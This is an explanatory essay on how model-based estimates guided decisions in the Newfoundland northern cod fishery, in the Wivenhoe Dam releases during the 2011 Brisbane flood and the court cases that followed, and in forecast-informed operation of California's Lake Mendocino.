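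Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. Trawler crews go where they expect cod, tell each other what they find and buy better sonar. Cod also gather in dense shoals, which a fleet can keep finding as the stock shrinks. Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, found that catch rates for northern cod rose as the stock declined. The problem is common elsewhere. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) compared commercial catch rates with research surveys in 297 data series and estimated an average β between 0.64 and 0.75. With β at 0.7, a 75% fall in the stock would appear as a 62% fall in catch rates. Catch rates have the same weakness as rangers' snare records, because both come from places that people chose expecting to find something.

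### The doubters and the moratorium

Inshore fishers were among the first to distrust the assessments. Many fished near the coast with traps and other fixed gear, which catch only the cod that swim to them, and their catches fell in the first half of the 1980s. One official explanation was that cold water was keeping the fish offshore. The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association commissioned a review from three biologists, Keats, Steele and Green, who argued in 1986 that the department had overestimated the stock. George Winters, a scientist at the department, raised similar doubts in an internal paper that year.

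Early in 1989 the department's scientists cut their estimate sharply. Keeping to the target harvest rate would have meant a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the 266,000 tonnes allowed in 1988. The government feared job losses and set the limit at 235,000 tonnes. In 1990 an independent panel led by Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University in Newfoundland, found that the scientists had been too confident in their predictions and called for lower catches. The limit for 1991 was still about 190,000 tonnes.

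On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year moratorium, which put some 30,000 people out of work. The moratorium lasted 32 years, though small inshore fisheries continued in most of them.

### Three explanations for the collapse

Hutchings and Myers (1994), in *What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?*, blamed overfishing. They found little support for the idea that a harsher environment had killed the cod, noting that the stock had survived cold periods before. To explain how the overfishing came about, Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, pointed to the use of commercial catch rates as an index of stock size, and to optimistic long-term forecasts that encouraged the industry to build more capacity than the stock could support.

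Fisheries and Oceans Canada now gives the environment a larger part in the cod's collapse. It associates the collapse of the region's marine ecosystems with extreme cold and overfishing, and notes that capelin, the small fish that cod feed on, collapsed in 1991. Its model estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate that would kill 92% of the fish in a year. This estimate is weaker evidence for the environment's role than it seems, because such models tend to count any death they cannot assign to fishing as natural. The model makes some allowance for unreported catches, but if crews threw back more dead cod than it allows for, the estimate includes some of those deaths.

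Until 1988, ministers were working from estimates that were too high, so model error can explain much of the excess catch. In 1989 the government had a corrected estimate and still allowed 88% more than the scientists' figure, so model error cannot explain that year's excess. Cold water and scarce capelin may then have killed many of the remaining cod, but fishing had already made the stock small. In the same assessment, the estimated death rate from fishing was higher than the rate from natural causes through most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s.

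### Retrospective bias

Scientists can check for overestimation by comparing an assessment's estimate for its final year with later estimates for the same year, made with more data. If the earlier estimates are consistently too high, or consistently too low, the assessment has retrospective bias, whereas random error would make some too high and others too low.

The usual measure is Mohn's rho, after the Canadian fisheries scientist Robert Mohn. An analyst removes the latest year of data, runs the model again and notes the biomass in the new final year. She then removes another year and repeats the exercise. Rho is the average of

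(estimate from the shortened data − estimate from the full data) / estimate from the full data.

Suppose the full data put a stock at 400,000 tonnes in each of three years, and the shortened runs gave 600,000, 520,000 and 440,000. The errors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so rho, their average, is 0.3, and the model has typically overestimated the latest year by 30%. Some agencies correct for this by dividing the current estimate by 1 + rho. The herring assessment had a rho of −0.15, which means it had been underestimating the stock. A rho of zero shows only that the shortened runs agree on average with the full run, and both can be wrong if M is wrong in the same way every year.

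Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to published assessments in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, so their comparison also includes changes that scientists made to the models. Using 986 assessments of 230 stocks, they compared each older estimate of depletion with the estimate for the same year in the stock's latest assessment. Depletion is spawning biomass, which they define as the total weight of mature females, as a share of its historical maximum.

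The older assessments overestimated that share by 11.5% on average. They were too high for 152 of the 230 stocks, and 8.5% of the estimates were more than twice the later value. The bias was worst for the stocks in the poorest condition. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for stocks on the threshold of collapse had halved, while those for undepleted stocks had risen by 23%.

Edgar and colleagues also found what they call phantom recoveries. When estimates are too high only for the last year or two of a series, a flat stock appears to be growing, and managers may relax limits because of a recovery that later assessments erase. After adjusting for past bias, the researchers estimated that 24 of the 230 stocks had collapsed, which is the paper's widely quoted "85% more" than the 13 shown by current assessments.

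Edgar and colleagues treated the latest assessment of each stock as the most accurate, which is reasonable on average but uncertain for any one stock. They also used it to decide which stocks counted as overfished. A stock whose latest estimate happens to be too low is more likely to be classed as overfished, and its older estimates will then look too high. They got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, but those figures came from the same assessments, so the check is only partial. This selection effect could exaggerate the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks, but it would not explain why estimates were too high on average across all 230 stocks.

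Assessment scientists have disagreed about how to respond to these findings. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington said in an article republished by Saving Seafood (2024) that many of the proposed reforms "are already in place", and that many managers already compare earlier estimates with later ones. This is a fair reply to the recommendations, but it doesn't explain the measured bias, and Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments were less biased. In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, Froese and Pauly (2024) sided with Edgar and colleagues and argued for simpler models. They recommended that managers use the lower confidence limit of the biomass estimate when in doubt.

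Optimism could also enter after the modelling. If officials ask for a review mainly when an assessment is unfavourable, reviewers will correct more underestimates than overestimates, even if the original models were unbiased.

### Reopening the fishery in 2024

Canada sorts fish stocks into three zones. A stock below its limit reference point is in the Critical Zone, one above its upper stock reference is in the Healthy Zone, and one between the two is in the Cautious Zone. The old limit for northern cod was its average spawning biomass in the 1980s, and in 2021 the stock was at about half that level.

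In 2023 a scientific review approved a new model that goes back to 1954, estimates mortality separately by age and year, and uses capelin data to improve its estimates of natural mortality. The review also lowered the limit to 40% of the spawning biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch. Under the new standard, the stock had been in the Cautious Zone from 2016 to 2021, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing prepared for Parliament. A longer record is a good reason to revisit a limit. But growth in the stock explains little of the change of zone, because the latest assessment describes the stock as stable from 2016 to 2024.

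Officials advised against a full reopening. They recommended keeping a small "stewardship" fishery at 13,000 tonnes (Dean-Simmons, 2024, *Canada's fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal*). Political advisers in the minister's office thought reopening would be "politically a victory", according to National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*. In June the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, ended the moratorium and set a commercial limit of 18,000 tonnes. Noel Cadigan, who had developed an earlier version of the stock's assessment model, said he was baffled (CBC, republished by Saving Seafood, 2024).

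The public learned of this advice because the inshore fishers' union sought an injunction. FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024) describes documents the government then filed, including one that offered the minister three options. She had the legal power to choose among them. The documents made it possible to separate her responsibility for the catch limit from the scientists' responsibility for the estimate, which had been harder to do in the 1980s.

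### The 2026 assessment and the new limit

The commercial limit rose to 38,000 tonnes for 2025–26. The March 2026 assessment estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. That estimate is 2.3 times the limit reference point, and the assessment gave a 70% probability that the stock is in the Healthy Zone. In June the government raised the limit to 59,000 tonnes and described the decision as a total harvest rate of 12% (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, said it remained concerned about the stock's long-term sustainability.

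The assessment did not recommend a single catch. It projected the stock to 2029 under several levels of total removals, which include recreational and other catches as well as the commercial limit:

| Removals per year (tonnes) | Chance of decline by 2029 | Chance of Critical Zone in 2029 | Chance of Healthy Zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 42,867 (authorised for 2025–26) | 36% | 3% | 68% |
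| 64,301 | 44% | 5% | 60% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% | 53% |

If the 12% refers to spawning biomass, it is about 65,000 tonnes, so the third row is closest to the government's decision. The minister accepted a somewhat higher chance of decline in return for a much larger catch. That choice is defensible if the probabilities are calibrated, but there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

The projections hold capelin at its average for 2024–26, when it was close to its highest level since the collapse. Natural mortality in 2025 was 0.26, a rate at which about 23% of the cod die in a year. The average since 1995 is 0.47, or about 37%. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that capelin is hard to predict and that the projections do not directly include this uncertainty.

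Recent versions of the model also had a retrospective problem, which the scientists removed by leaving out all tagging data since 2020. Scientists tag cod and use the number of tags that fishers return to estimate how heavily the stock is fished. Catches had risen but tag returns had not, so the tagging data conflicted with the catch and survey data. Fishers may be returning fewer of the tags they find, or the programme may be missing cod in the north, where numbers appear to be growing. The survey may also have become less reliable as cod moved into areas it does not cover. Leaving out conflicting data makes a model more stable even if those data were correct. The department calls the exclusion an interim measure and says the cause of the conflict needs investigation.

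Successive assessments have also lowered both zone boundaries, the limit and the upper reference, partly because cod are now smaller at a given age. The department warns that the stock's status has improved with each assessment by more than the growth in biomass supports.

The rule that Froese and Pauly favour would have changed northern cod's classification, and the minister would have been setting a catch for a stock in the Cautious Zone. At the lower confidence limit, northern cod is at 1.4 times its limit reference point, and the Healthy Zone begins at twice that point. Confidence intervals can also be too narrow. Edgar and colleagues found that estimates for the same year typically changed by a factor of 1.4 between assessments. A downward revision of that size would put northern cod at 387,000 tonnes, below the published interval.

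Fishers reported scarce cod in the 1980s but now report abundance. In 2026 FFAW-Unifor quoted a fisher who had landed more than 60,000 pounds of cod in three days near Bonavista, with several boats catching steadily in the same area. He may well be right about the stock, but boats that search for cod with a sounder can have good catches even when the stock is shrinking. His report is therefore weaker evidence of abundance than empty coastal traps were of scarcity. Surveys are a better guide, but the assessment lists no autumn trawl survey for 2021 or 2022, and the 2025 survey was incomplete.

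### Testing a catch rule on simulated fish

Management strategy evaluation assumes that the stock assessment may be wrong. Analysts build several simulated stocks, each based on different assumptions. One might have high natural mortality, and another might have catch rates that stay high while the stock declines. The computer generates the imperfect data that scientists would collect from each stock, feeds those data into a proposed catch rule, removes the resulting catch and repeats the process over simulated decades. The analysts know the true size of every simulated stock, so they can see which rules overfish it.

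Suppose a stock has fallen from 1 million tonnes to 500,000 and grows by 20% a year before fishing. Managers estimate its size from catch rates, assuming that β is 1, and allow a catch of 20% of their estimate. If the assumption is correct, the catch equals the growth and the stock stays at 500,000 tonnes. If β is really 0.5, they estimate 707,000 tonnes in the first year and allow a catch of 141,000, while the stock grows by only 100,000. After ten years under this rule, 38,000 tonnes are left. A 10% rule lets the stock grow whether β is 1 or 0.5, but it halves the first year's catch. Managers can decide whether that protection is worth the lost income before anyone has a stake in a particular year's estimate.

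The method can protect a stock only against errors that the analysts thought to simulate. Analysts in 1985 who had tried values of M between 0.1 and 0.4 would not have seen what happens in a year when it reached 2.5, and a warming ocean may produce other conditions outside the range that analysts test. Testing a wider range helps, but a rule that protected the stock in every conceivable case would allow almost no fishing.

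A tested rule also works only if the minister follows it. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026) reports that the government has adopted a management procedure to inform each year's catch limit for cod off Newfoundland's south coast. Northern cod still has no defined target biomass or maximum harvest rate, so the minister decides each year how much of the estimated stock fishers may catch.

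## Dam releases in the 2011 Brisbane flood: who answers for a decision made with a model

In January 2011 the Brisbane River flooded large areas of Brisbane and Ipswich, in Queensland, Australia. Much of the water came through Wivenhoe Dam, built upstream partly to protect those cities. Four engineers decided how much water to release and when, using a river model, weather forecasts and an operating manual. Over the next ten years an inquiry, an anti-corruption body and two courts examined their decisions and reached different conclusions, largely because they were answering different questions.

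### Two jobs for one reservoir

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for south-east Queensland and also holds back floodwater. Stored drinking water takes up space that could hold floodwater, so operators divide the reservoir by level. The full supply level is 67 metres above a datum close to sea level, according to the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). Water below that level is for supply, and the space above it is temporary flood storage, which operators normally empty within seven days of a flood's peak.

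They cannot safely fill all of that space. At about 75.7 metres the lake would start to wash away the first of three "fuse plugs", embankments designed to erode before water can pour over the main dam. Losing the plug would send a large, uncontrolled flow downstream. At 80 metres the dam itself could fail.

Releasing water early makes room in the dam for floodwater, but the forecast rain may never come, or it may fall downstream of the dam. About half of the Brisbane River's catchment lies below Wivenhoe Dam, where Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River join the river. Water from the dam takes about 16 hours to reach the Bremer junction and another 10 to reach the city centre, according to the trial judgment, *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2019). If a storm breaks over the tributaries in that time, the engineers cannot get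 the water back. Waiting avoids that mistake but uses up flood storage, and if the rain continues, the engineers may have to release far more water at once to save the dam.

To hold back 3,000 cubic metres a second for 12 hours at the height of a flood, engineers need about 130 million cubic metres of empty space in the reservoir. They could create it by releasing an extra 500 cubic metres a second over the previous three days. A modest early release can therefore replace a much larger late one if the river has room for it.

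### The model and the manual

The engineers had a real-time flood model that converted rainfall into inflows to the dams and flows downstream. They could run it using only rain that had already fallen, which they called "rain on the ground", or add forecast rain. A run without forecast rain is also a forecast, since it assumes that the rain is about to stop, although its reliance on measurements makes it sound more cautious.

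The manual ranked the engineers' objectives. They had to keep the dams safe, then protect urban areas, then limit disruption to rural life, and then leave the reservoirs full after the flood. Protecting river wildlife came last. For Wivenhoe, the manual had four strategies:

- W1 kept low-lying rural bridges open, and its upper limit was a lake level of 68.5 metres.
- W2 was a transition between W1 and W3.
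- W3 gave priority to urban areas. The aim was to keep the river below 4,000 cubic metres a second at Moggill, a gauge just below the Bremer junction. Above that flow, the manual's authors expected homes and businesses to start flooding.
- W4 gave priority to the safety of the dam, which became the main concern at 74 metres.

The engineers had to choose a strategy based on the lake level, but people disputed whether that meant the current level or the predicted one. If it meant the predicted level, the engineers also needed to know whether to include forecast rain and whether to allow for the water they planned to release.

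### From 2 to 12 January

Late 2010 was wet, and by early January the ground was saturated. Wivenhoe Dam and the smaller Somerset Dam upstream were slightly above their full supply levels. The sequence below comes from the two judgments.

| Date and time | Rain and water | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Wivenhoe at 67.1 m | Ended the December flood operation and stopped releases |
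| 3–5 January | Forecasts worsened, and significant rain fell on 5 January | Made no releases |
| 6 January, 7 am | Rain continued, with much more forecast | Declared a new flood event |
| 7 January, afternoon | Flow from the tributaries had covered Burtons Bridge | Began releases |
| 8 January, 8 am | The lake passed 68.5 m as the rain eased | Kept releases low enough to leave the remaining bridges open |
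| 9 January | Extreme rain began | Increased releases, but still not enough to cover the bridges |
| 10 January | Extreme rain continued | Delayed a larger increase for fear of flooding homes at 3,500 m³/s, although the manual's threshold was 4,000 |
| 11 January, 8 am to 7 pm | Inflow exceeded 10,000 m³/s by 10 am, and the lake rose to 74.97 m | Opened the gates further, with releases peaking at 7,464 m³/s |
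| 12 January, 1–2 pm | Flow at Moggill peaked at 10,420 to 10,700 m³/s | |

Between 350 and 400 millimetres of rain fell above the dams from 9 to 11 January. Over a catchment of about 7,000 square kilometres, that is 2.5 to 2.8 billion cubic metres, roughly Wivenhoe's entire capacity, including the part already filled with drinking water. Some of the rain soaked into the ground or stayed in Somerset Dam.

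Releases from Wivenhoe made up 39% to 51% of the peak flow at Moggill, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019). The rest, at least 5,100 cubic metres a second, was enough by itself to exceed the 4,000 threshold, so some flooding was likely even if no water from the dam had been passing Moggill at that hour. Better decisions could have reduced the number of flooded buildings and the depth of the water, but they could not have prevented all flooding in the city.

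### The inquiry and the misconduct referral

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry, led by the judge Catherine Holmes, had to assess whether the dams' operators had followed their procedures and whether those procedures were suitable. Jerrard (2012) quotes these terms of reference in advice on the engineers' conduct. The inquiry did not have to decide whether anyone owed damages.

The inquiry published an interim report in August 2011 but reopened its hearings in February 2012. By then there were reports that Seqwater, the state-owned authority that owns Wivenhoe Dam, had breached the manual and that its engineers had given misleading evidence. Seqwater called the claims baseless. The inquiry wanted sworn evidence from the people who had operated the dam and those who had prepared the records of their decisions, and it heard 27 witnesses over ten days, according to Water Power Magazine.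 It examined whether the written account of which strategy the engineers had used, and when, reflected choices they made during the flood or had been worked out afterwards.

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry (2012) found in its final report, published on 16 March 2012, that the engineers had not complied with the manual and that the manual needed a thorough review. Claims Journal (2012) reported that Seqwater had used the wrong release strategy in the days before the flood.

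The poor records were a problem again at the trial. Saved model runs show what information an engineer had, but not which strategy he thought he was following. Terry Malone, one of Seqwater's two engineers, eventually accepted that he could not remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood. The judge refused to rely on the contested evidence of two of Malone's colleagues, John Tibaldi and Robert Ayre, unless independent evidence supported it. The engineers could have avoided much of this argument by recording each change of strategy at the time, along with the forecast and lake level behind it.

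The state premier referred the engineers to Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission on the day the final report came out. The commission had to consider whether any of them had committed a crime or official misconduct, and it hired John Jerrard, a retired appeal judge, to examine the evidence. He noted that the inquiry had not criticised the engineers for adopting W4, even though this made some flooding of Brisbane inevitable. The commission found too little evidence to support charges, according to Government Career's *Wivenhoe Dam engineers cleared of wrongdoing*. This is consistent with the inquiry's findings, because engineers can breach a manual without committing a crime.

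### The 2019 judgment

Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sports shop in Brisbane, brought a class action in 2014 on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. The case went to a court in New South Wales, apparently because Queensland had no class-action law at the time. The defendants were the engineers' employers: Seqwater, SunWater (a state-owned company that employed Ayre, the senior flood engineer) and the State of Queensland (which employed the fourth engineer, John Ruffini).

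The Supreme Court of New South Wales judged the engineers by the standard of a reasonably competent flood engineer. Under Queensland law, professionals are not negligent if they act in a way that many respected peers accept as competent practice. The defendants argued that dam operators normally base releases on rain that has already fallen, because rainfall forecasts are too uncertain. Justice Beech-Jones found no such general practice. Whether engineers use forecasts usually depends on their dam's manual, which reflects the dam's capacity, its catchment and the quality of local forecasts. Experts on both sides agreed that a competent engineer follows the manual.

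Wivenhoe's manual referred to rainfall forecasts twelve times and required the engineers to use the "best forecast rainfall" when predicting lake levels. An earlier version had based strategies on observed levels, but the engineers had helped to write the new one. The judge accepted that forecasts were uncertain but thought the manual dealt with this by ranking the objectives. In his view, the engineers should therefore have been willing to flood rural bridges, perhaps unnecessarily, to lower the risk to the city.

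The cost-loss rule supports this ranking. If closing the bridges would cost $5 million and an early release would prevent $500 million of damage in a major flood, the release is worthwhile when the chance of that flood is above 1%. Because this threshold is so low, even a quite unreliable forecast can justify a release. But the calculation leaves out the risk that the released water will add to a flood from the tributaries, which is why the engineers also had to watch the flow at Moggill.

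The engineers said they used forecasts for "situational awareness" and to reduce releases when rain threatened downstream. The judge concluded that they had in substance ignored the forecasts, since they never released water in response to predicted rain above the dams. He also found their planning inconsistent, because they assumed that no more rain would fall above the dams but allowed for rain below them over the next 12 to 15 hours, followed by dry weather. They therefore underestimated how much water they would have to release and overestimated how easily they could release it later. If he was right, the engineers relied too little on the forecasts.

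In the judge's view, the engineers had failed to follow a manual they had helped to write, and he did not regard this as a matter of honest mistakes made under pressure. He found all three defendants liable in negligence, and liability was later divided 50% to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State. Seqwater tried to recover its losses from SunWater, but a clause in their contract excluded consequential losses.

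### The settlements and the 2021 appeal

Barry Nilsson's *Court finds dam operators liable for causing the Brisbane floods* reported that the State decided not to appeal. Seqwater and SunWater both appealed. SunWater and the State then settled with the class, and a judge approved the agreement on 4 May 2021, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Maurice Blackburn. Seqwater, the only remaining appellant, won its appeal that September.

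The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had applied the wrong standard of care to Seqwater. Under section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable. The appeal judges illustrated the difference with a scale of four categories, from mildest to most serious. The first two, a correct decision that turns out badly and a reasonable error of judgement, are not negligent. The third is conduct that a reasonable person would have avoided, for which an ordinary defendant is liable. A public authority is liable only for the fourth, which is conduct that meets the section 36 test. Departing from the manual was not enough by itself to put Seqwater in that category.

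The appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecast rain into account, not just rain already on the ground. But they disagreed with the trial judge about how to predict the lake level. The trial judge had accepted that engineers should choose a strategy based on how high the lake would rise if they released no water.

Suppose the lake stands at 68 metres. The forecast rain would raise it to 74.5 metres if the gates stayed shut, but to only 72 metres under the planned releases. On the trial judge's reading, the engineers should prepare for W4. On the appeal judges' reading, they may plan for a peak of 72 metres and choose W3.

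The appeal judges read the manual's forecast peak as allowing for planned releases. They pointed to a passage about avoiding the fuse plugs, where the forecast makes sense only if read that way. Theirs is the more natural reading, since engineers also do not expect to keep the gates shut throughout a flood. But allowing for releases lowers the forecast peak, and the lower figure is reliable only if the river will have room for the released water. A flood on the tributaries could remove that room, so the prediction comes to depend on a second uncertain forecast, of rain below the dam.

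The trial judge's findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January relied on the no-release assumption. The appeal judges held that, without this assumption, the evidence did not show that a competent engineer must have adopted the strategies the trial judge preferred. They also gave weight to the fact that Seqwater's engineers had worked by consensus and followed the strategy of the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater.

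As a result, Seqwater, the dam's owner, which had been assigned half of the liability, owed the class nothing. SunWater and the State had already settled, and the appeal judges did not have to decide whether SunWater was liable. Their judgment shows that the case against Seqwater did not meet a demanding legal test, not that the releases were well chosen.

### What the engineers could have known

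The worst rain fell after most of the disputed decisions and was heavier than forecasters had predicted. It would therefore be unfair to judge the engineers by the flood that followed rather than by what they could have known when they made each decision.

The decision to stop releases on 2 January appears sound, because the lake was only 10 centimetres above full supply level and the appeal judges found that the forecasts did not then predict significant rain. The engineers' inaction over the next three days is harder to judge, because the forecasts worsened. But Rodriguez accepted on appeal that, once the December operation had ended, the manual did not allow a new round of releases until the lake passed 67.25 metres.

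By the evening of 7 January the case for acting was stronger. The trial judge found that forecasts of every length pointed to at least W3, with releases as large as the limit at Moggill allowed. The next morning the lake was above the upper limit for W1, which gave the engineers a reason to change strategy that did not depend on forecasts. They still gave priority to protecting the bridges through 9 January. The trial judge considered this inconsistent with any reading of the manual, including the engineers' own. Of the criticisms of the engineers, this one is the hardest to dismiss as hindsight. In their favour, the rain had eased on 8 January, and water released that day would have reached the Bremer junction around the time the extreme rain began.

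The trial judge found that by the start of 10 January, urban flooding was virtually certain. Larger releases could still keep space in the dam for the peak, but the engineers now had to choose between causing some flooding immediately and risking more later. On 11 January they had little choice but to protect the dam.

### How much earlier releases would have helped

The main estimate came from Ronald Christensen, a civil engineer who testified for the plaintiff. He produced ten simulations of how the dams could have been run, each with a different start date or different assumptions. In them, he used forecasts to predict inflows, decided whether to save or use storage, set a release rate and revised it as new forecasts arrived.

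The defendants accused Christensen of using hindsight to choose his assumptions. The suspicion was reasonable, since he knew how much rain had fallen and the court had allowed him to revise his report in 2017 over their objections (Adley Burstyner, *QLD Floods Class Action (the first case)*, 2017). The trial judge shared the suspicion at first, but it faded during Christensen's 22 days of cross-examination. Two simulations that began at midnight at the start of 8 January offer better reassurance. One used eight-day forecasts and the other one-day forecasts, yet they led to essentially the same releases, so he could not have obtained that result simply by picking the forecast that turned out best.

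The trial judge accepted those two simulations and a third, Simulation C, which began on 2 January. He rejected others, including two that relied on operating Somerset's upper gates in a way that might have endangered that dam. The defendants criticised Christensen's work in detail but offered no alternative plan that used forecasts as the judge thought necessary. However, Andrew Ickert, an expert for SunWater, suggested different gate openings for 11 January, and the judge accepted that a competent engineer could have used them.

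Mustafa Altinakar, a mathematician at the University of Mississippi, estimated the damage by feeding Christensen's releases into a model that calculated water depths in 10-metre squares. The judge found that under Simulation C the sports shop would have stayed dry, and that earlier releases would also have avoided flood losses at the homes of three of the four sample claimants (counting a couple as one). He was not persuaded that they would have protected the fourth claimant's shipping container. The model was less reliable near the points where tributaries flowed in, so he said that courts should weigh its results alongside other evidence about each property. A defence expert called the model "pretty impressive" but said a better one existed, which nobody put in evidence.

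The trial judge's findings about the shop and the homes are a poor guide to what better decisions would have saved. They cover a handful of properties and assume releases starting on 2 January, which the appeal judges later held the engineers were not obliged to make. They do not show what larger releases from 8 January would have saved, which is the more relevant question.

### A new operating strategy

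After the inquiry, the state government commissioned a study of alternative ways to operate Wivenhoe and Somerset during floods. The government consulted the public and chose the option "Alternative Urban 3", according to the Queensland Government's *Flood mitigation studies and dam reviews*. Studying the options in advance lets the public debate how many bridge closures they will accept for a given reduction in urban flooding, because engineers have no time for that debate during a flood. The engineers must still decide during the flood how far to trust the forecast. Operators at Lake Mendocino in California have tested rules that specify in advance how much water they may release on the basis of a forecast.

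## Forecast-based reservoir operation at Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino is a reservoir in the Russian River basin in northern California. Like Wivenhoe, it stores drinking water and holds back floods. The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the dam and controls flood releases, while Sonoma Water, a local agency, controls releases from the stored supply. For about 60 years the Corps released winter floodwater under a rule that did not use weather forecasts. Since late 2018 it has used forecasts to decide whether some of that water can stay in the lake, an approach called Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO).

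### A wet December and a dry spring

The old rule was a guide curve, which set the most water the lake should hold on each day of the year. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as 68,400 acre-feet in midwinter and 111,000 in summer. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres, roughly what two homes use in a year.) Operators drew the lake down in October and could not begin refilling it until 1 March. If a winter storm raised the lake above the curve, they released the excess as quickly as they safely could, to make room for the next storm.

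In December 2012 heavy rain filled part of the flood space. The Corps released the water, and almost no rain followed. By May the lake was half full and much of the summer supply was gone, according to CBS News' *Sonoma County declares dry water supply for Russian River area*. The lake had little water to spare because changes at a hydroelectric project had cut its inflow from the neighbouring Eel River by 56% since 2006.

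The guide curve was based on how common big storms are in January, so operators had to keep the same space empty even in a week when forecasters saw no storm near California.

### From an ensemble to a release

The forecast-based rule comes from Delaney, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multipurpose Reservoir*. It works as follows:

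1. The National Weather Service's river forecast centre for California and Nevada issues an ensemble of inflow forecasts for the next 15 days.
2. The software adds each forecast to the water already in the lake, assuming that operators release nothing. This gives one possible future lake level for each member of the ensemble.
3. For each lead time, it calculates the share of members in which the lake rises above 111,000 acre-feet.
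4. It compares that share with a risk tolerance, the largest share the operators will accept at that lead time. The tolerance is low for the next few days and higher for later ones, because operators will have more chances to act before a distant storm arrives.
5. If the share is above the tolerance, the software looks for a release that brings it back down. The release must respect limits on how fast the flow may change and on the flow at Hopland, a flood-prone town downstream.

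The calculation starts again with each new forecast.

Suppose the lake holds 80,000 acre-feet in January, 31,000 below the limit, and the ensemble has ten members. The tolerances in this example are invented.

| Lead time | Members above the limit with no release | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 5 days | 3 of 10 | 10% |
| 10 days | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Only the five-day risk is too high. In seven of the ten forecast members, inflow by then totals 28,000 acre-feet or less, and in the other three it totals 33,000, 36,000 and 42,000. One member is allowed to stay above the limit, so the operators need to make room for 36,000 acre-feet, which means releasing 5,000 over five days, or 1,000 a day. If the next day's forecast shows the storm heading elsewhere, they can stop after losing 1,000 acre-feet. Under the old rule they would have released 11,600, whatever the forecast.

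The rule depends on a calibrated ensemble. If actual inflows ran 10% higher than every forecast in the example, three of the ten members would still exceed the limit after the release, which is three times the accepted risk. When Jasperse and colleagues checked forecasts recreated for past years, they found that inflow forecasts from December to March tended to be too low. The largest tenth of forecasts, which drive most of the important releases, were much more reliable at lead times of four days or more. At one to three days, even these ensembles may have been too narrow.

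### The simulated comparison with the old rule

Before recommending a permanent rule, the researchers simulated the old rule and four forecast-based ones using the weather of 1985 to 2017 and eight artificial floods, made by enlarging four historical floods. The last column below shows how much more water the lake held on 10 May, at the end of the refill season, in the median year.

| Simulated rule | How it works | Extra water on 10 May |
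|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble rule | No guide curve | 27% |
| Hybrid | Up to 80,050 acre-feet in midwinter if forecasts allow | 15% |
| Modified hybrid | Same, but refilling can start on 15 February | 20% |
| Five-day rule | One forecast, which selects among three guide curves | 18% |

The five-day rule allows almost as much extra storage as the modified hybrid and saves nearly as much water, without using an ensemble directly. The ensemble's advantage was larger in extreme floods. For a flood with a 1% chance in any year, the modified hybrid cut uncontrolled flow over the spillway by 80% compared with the old rule, and the five-day rule cut it by 61%. However, the researchers had to approximate the five-day forecasts from ensembles because the archive of actual forecasts did not cover the whole period.

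None of the rules made much difference to flood damage downstream. Average damage was $15.2 million a year under the old rule and $14.9 million under the modified hybrid, a difference Jasperse and colleagues do not consider significant. Most of the damage occurs around Guerneville, far downstream. Lake Mendocino and the larger Lake Sonoma together control only about 15% of the land that drains to Guerneville.

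The full ensemble rule saved the most water, but the team did not recommend it because the Corps' operators were not confident enough to work without a fixed upper bound. They had reason for caution, since the 33-year record contains few extreme storms and enlarging an old storm keeps its original pattern. In *Synthetic forecast ensembles for evaluating forecast informed reservoir operations*, Brodeur, Delaney and colleagues (2024) have since developed a way to generate artificial forecasts with realistic errors, so analysts can test a rule under more conditions than the record contains.

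### What happened in the lake, 2019 to 2026

The Corps tried the hybrid rule under temporary departures from its operating manual, which it calls major deviations. The first covered water year 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019), which had a wet winter. In mid-March the lake held nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than it would have under the old rule, but operators then increased releases, and the difference had disappeared by early April. Jasperse and colleagues nevertheless claim in their summary that FIRO increased water supply benefits in both trial years.

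In the second year, all three of the winter's major storms arrived before mid-December, February had no rain, and the nearby city of Ukiah had its third-driest winter in 127 years. Operators kept the early water, and by the end of winter the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more than it would have under the old rule. About 5,000 acre-feet of this came from the Eel River in February and would otherwise have gone to the sea.

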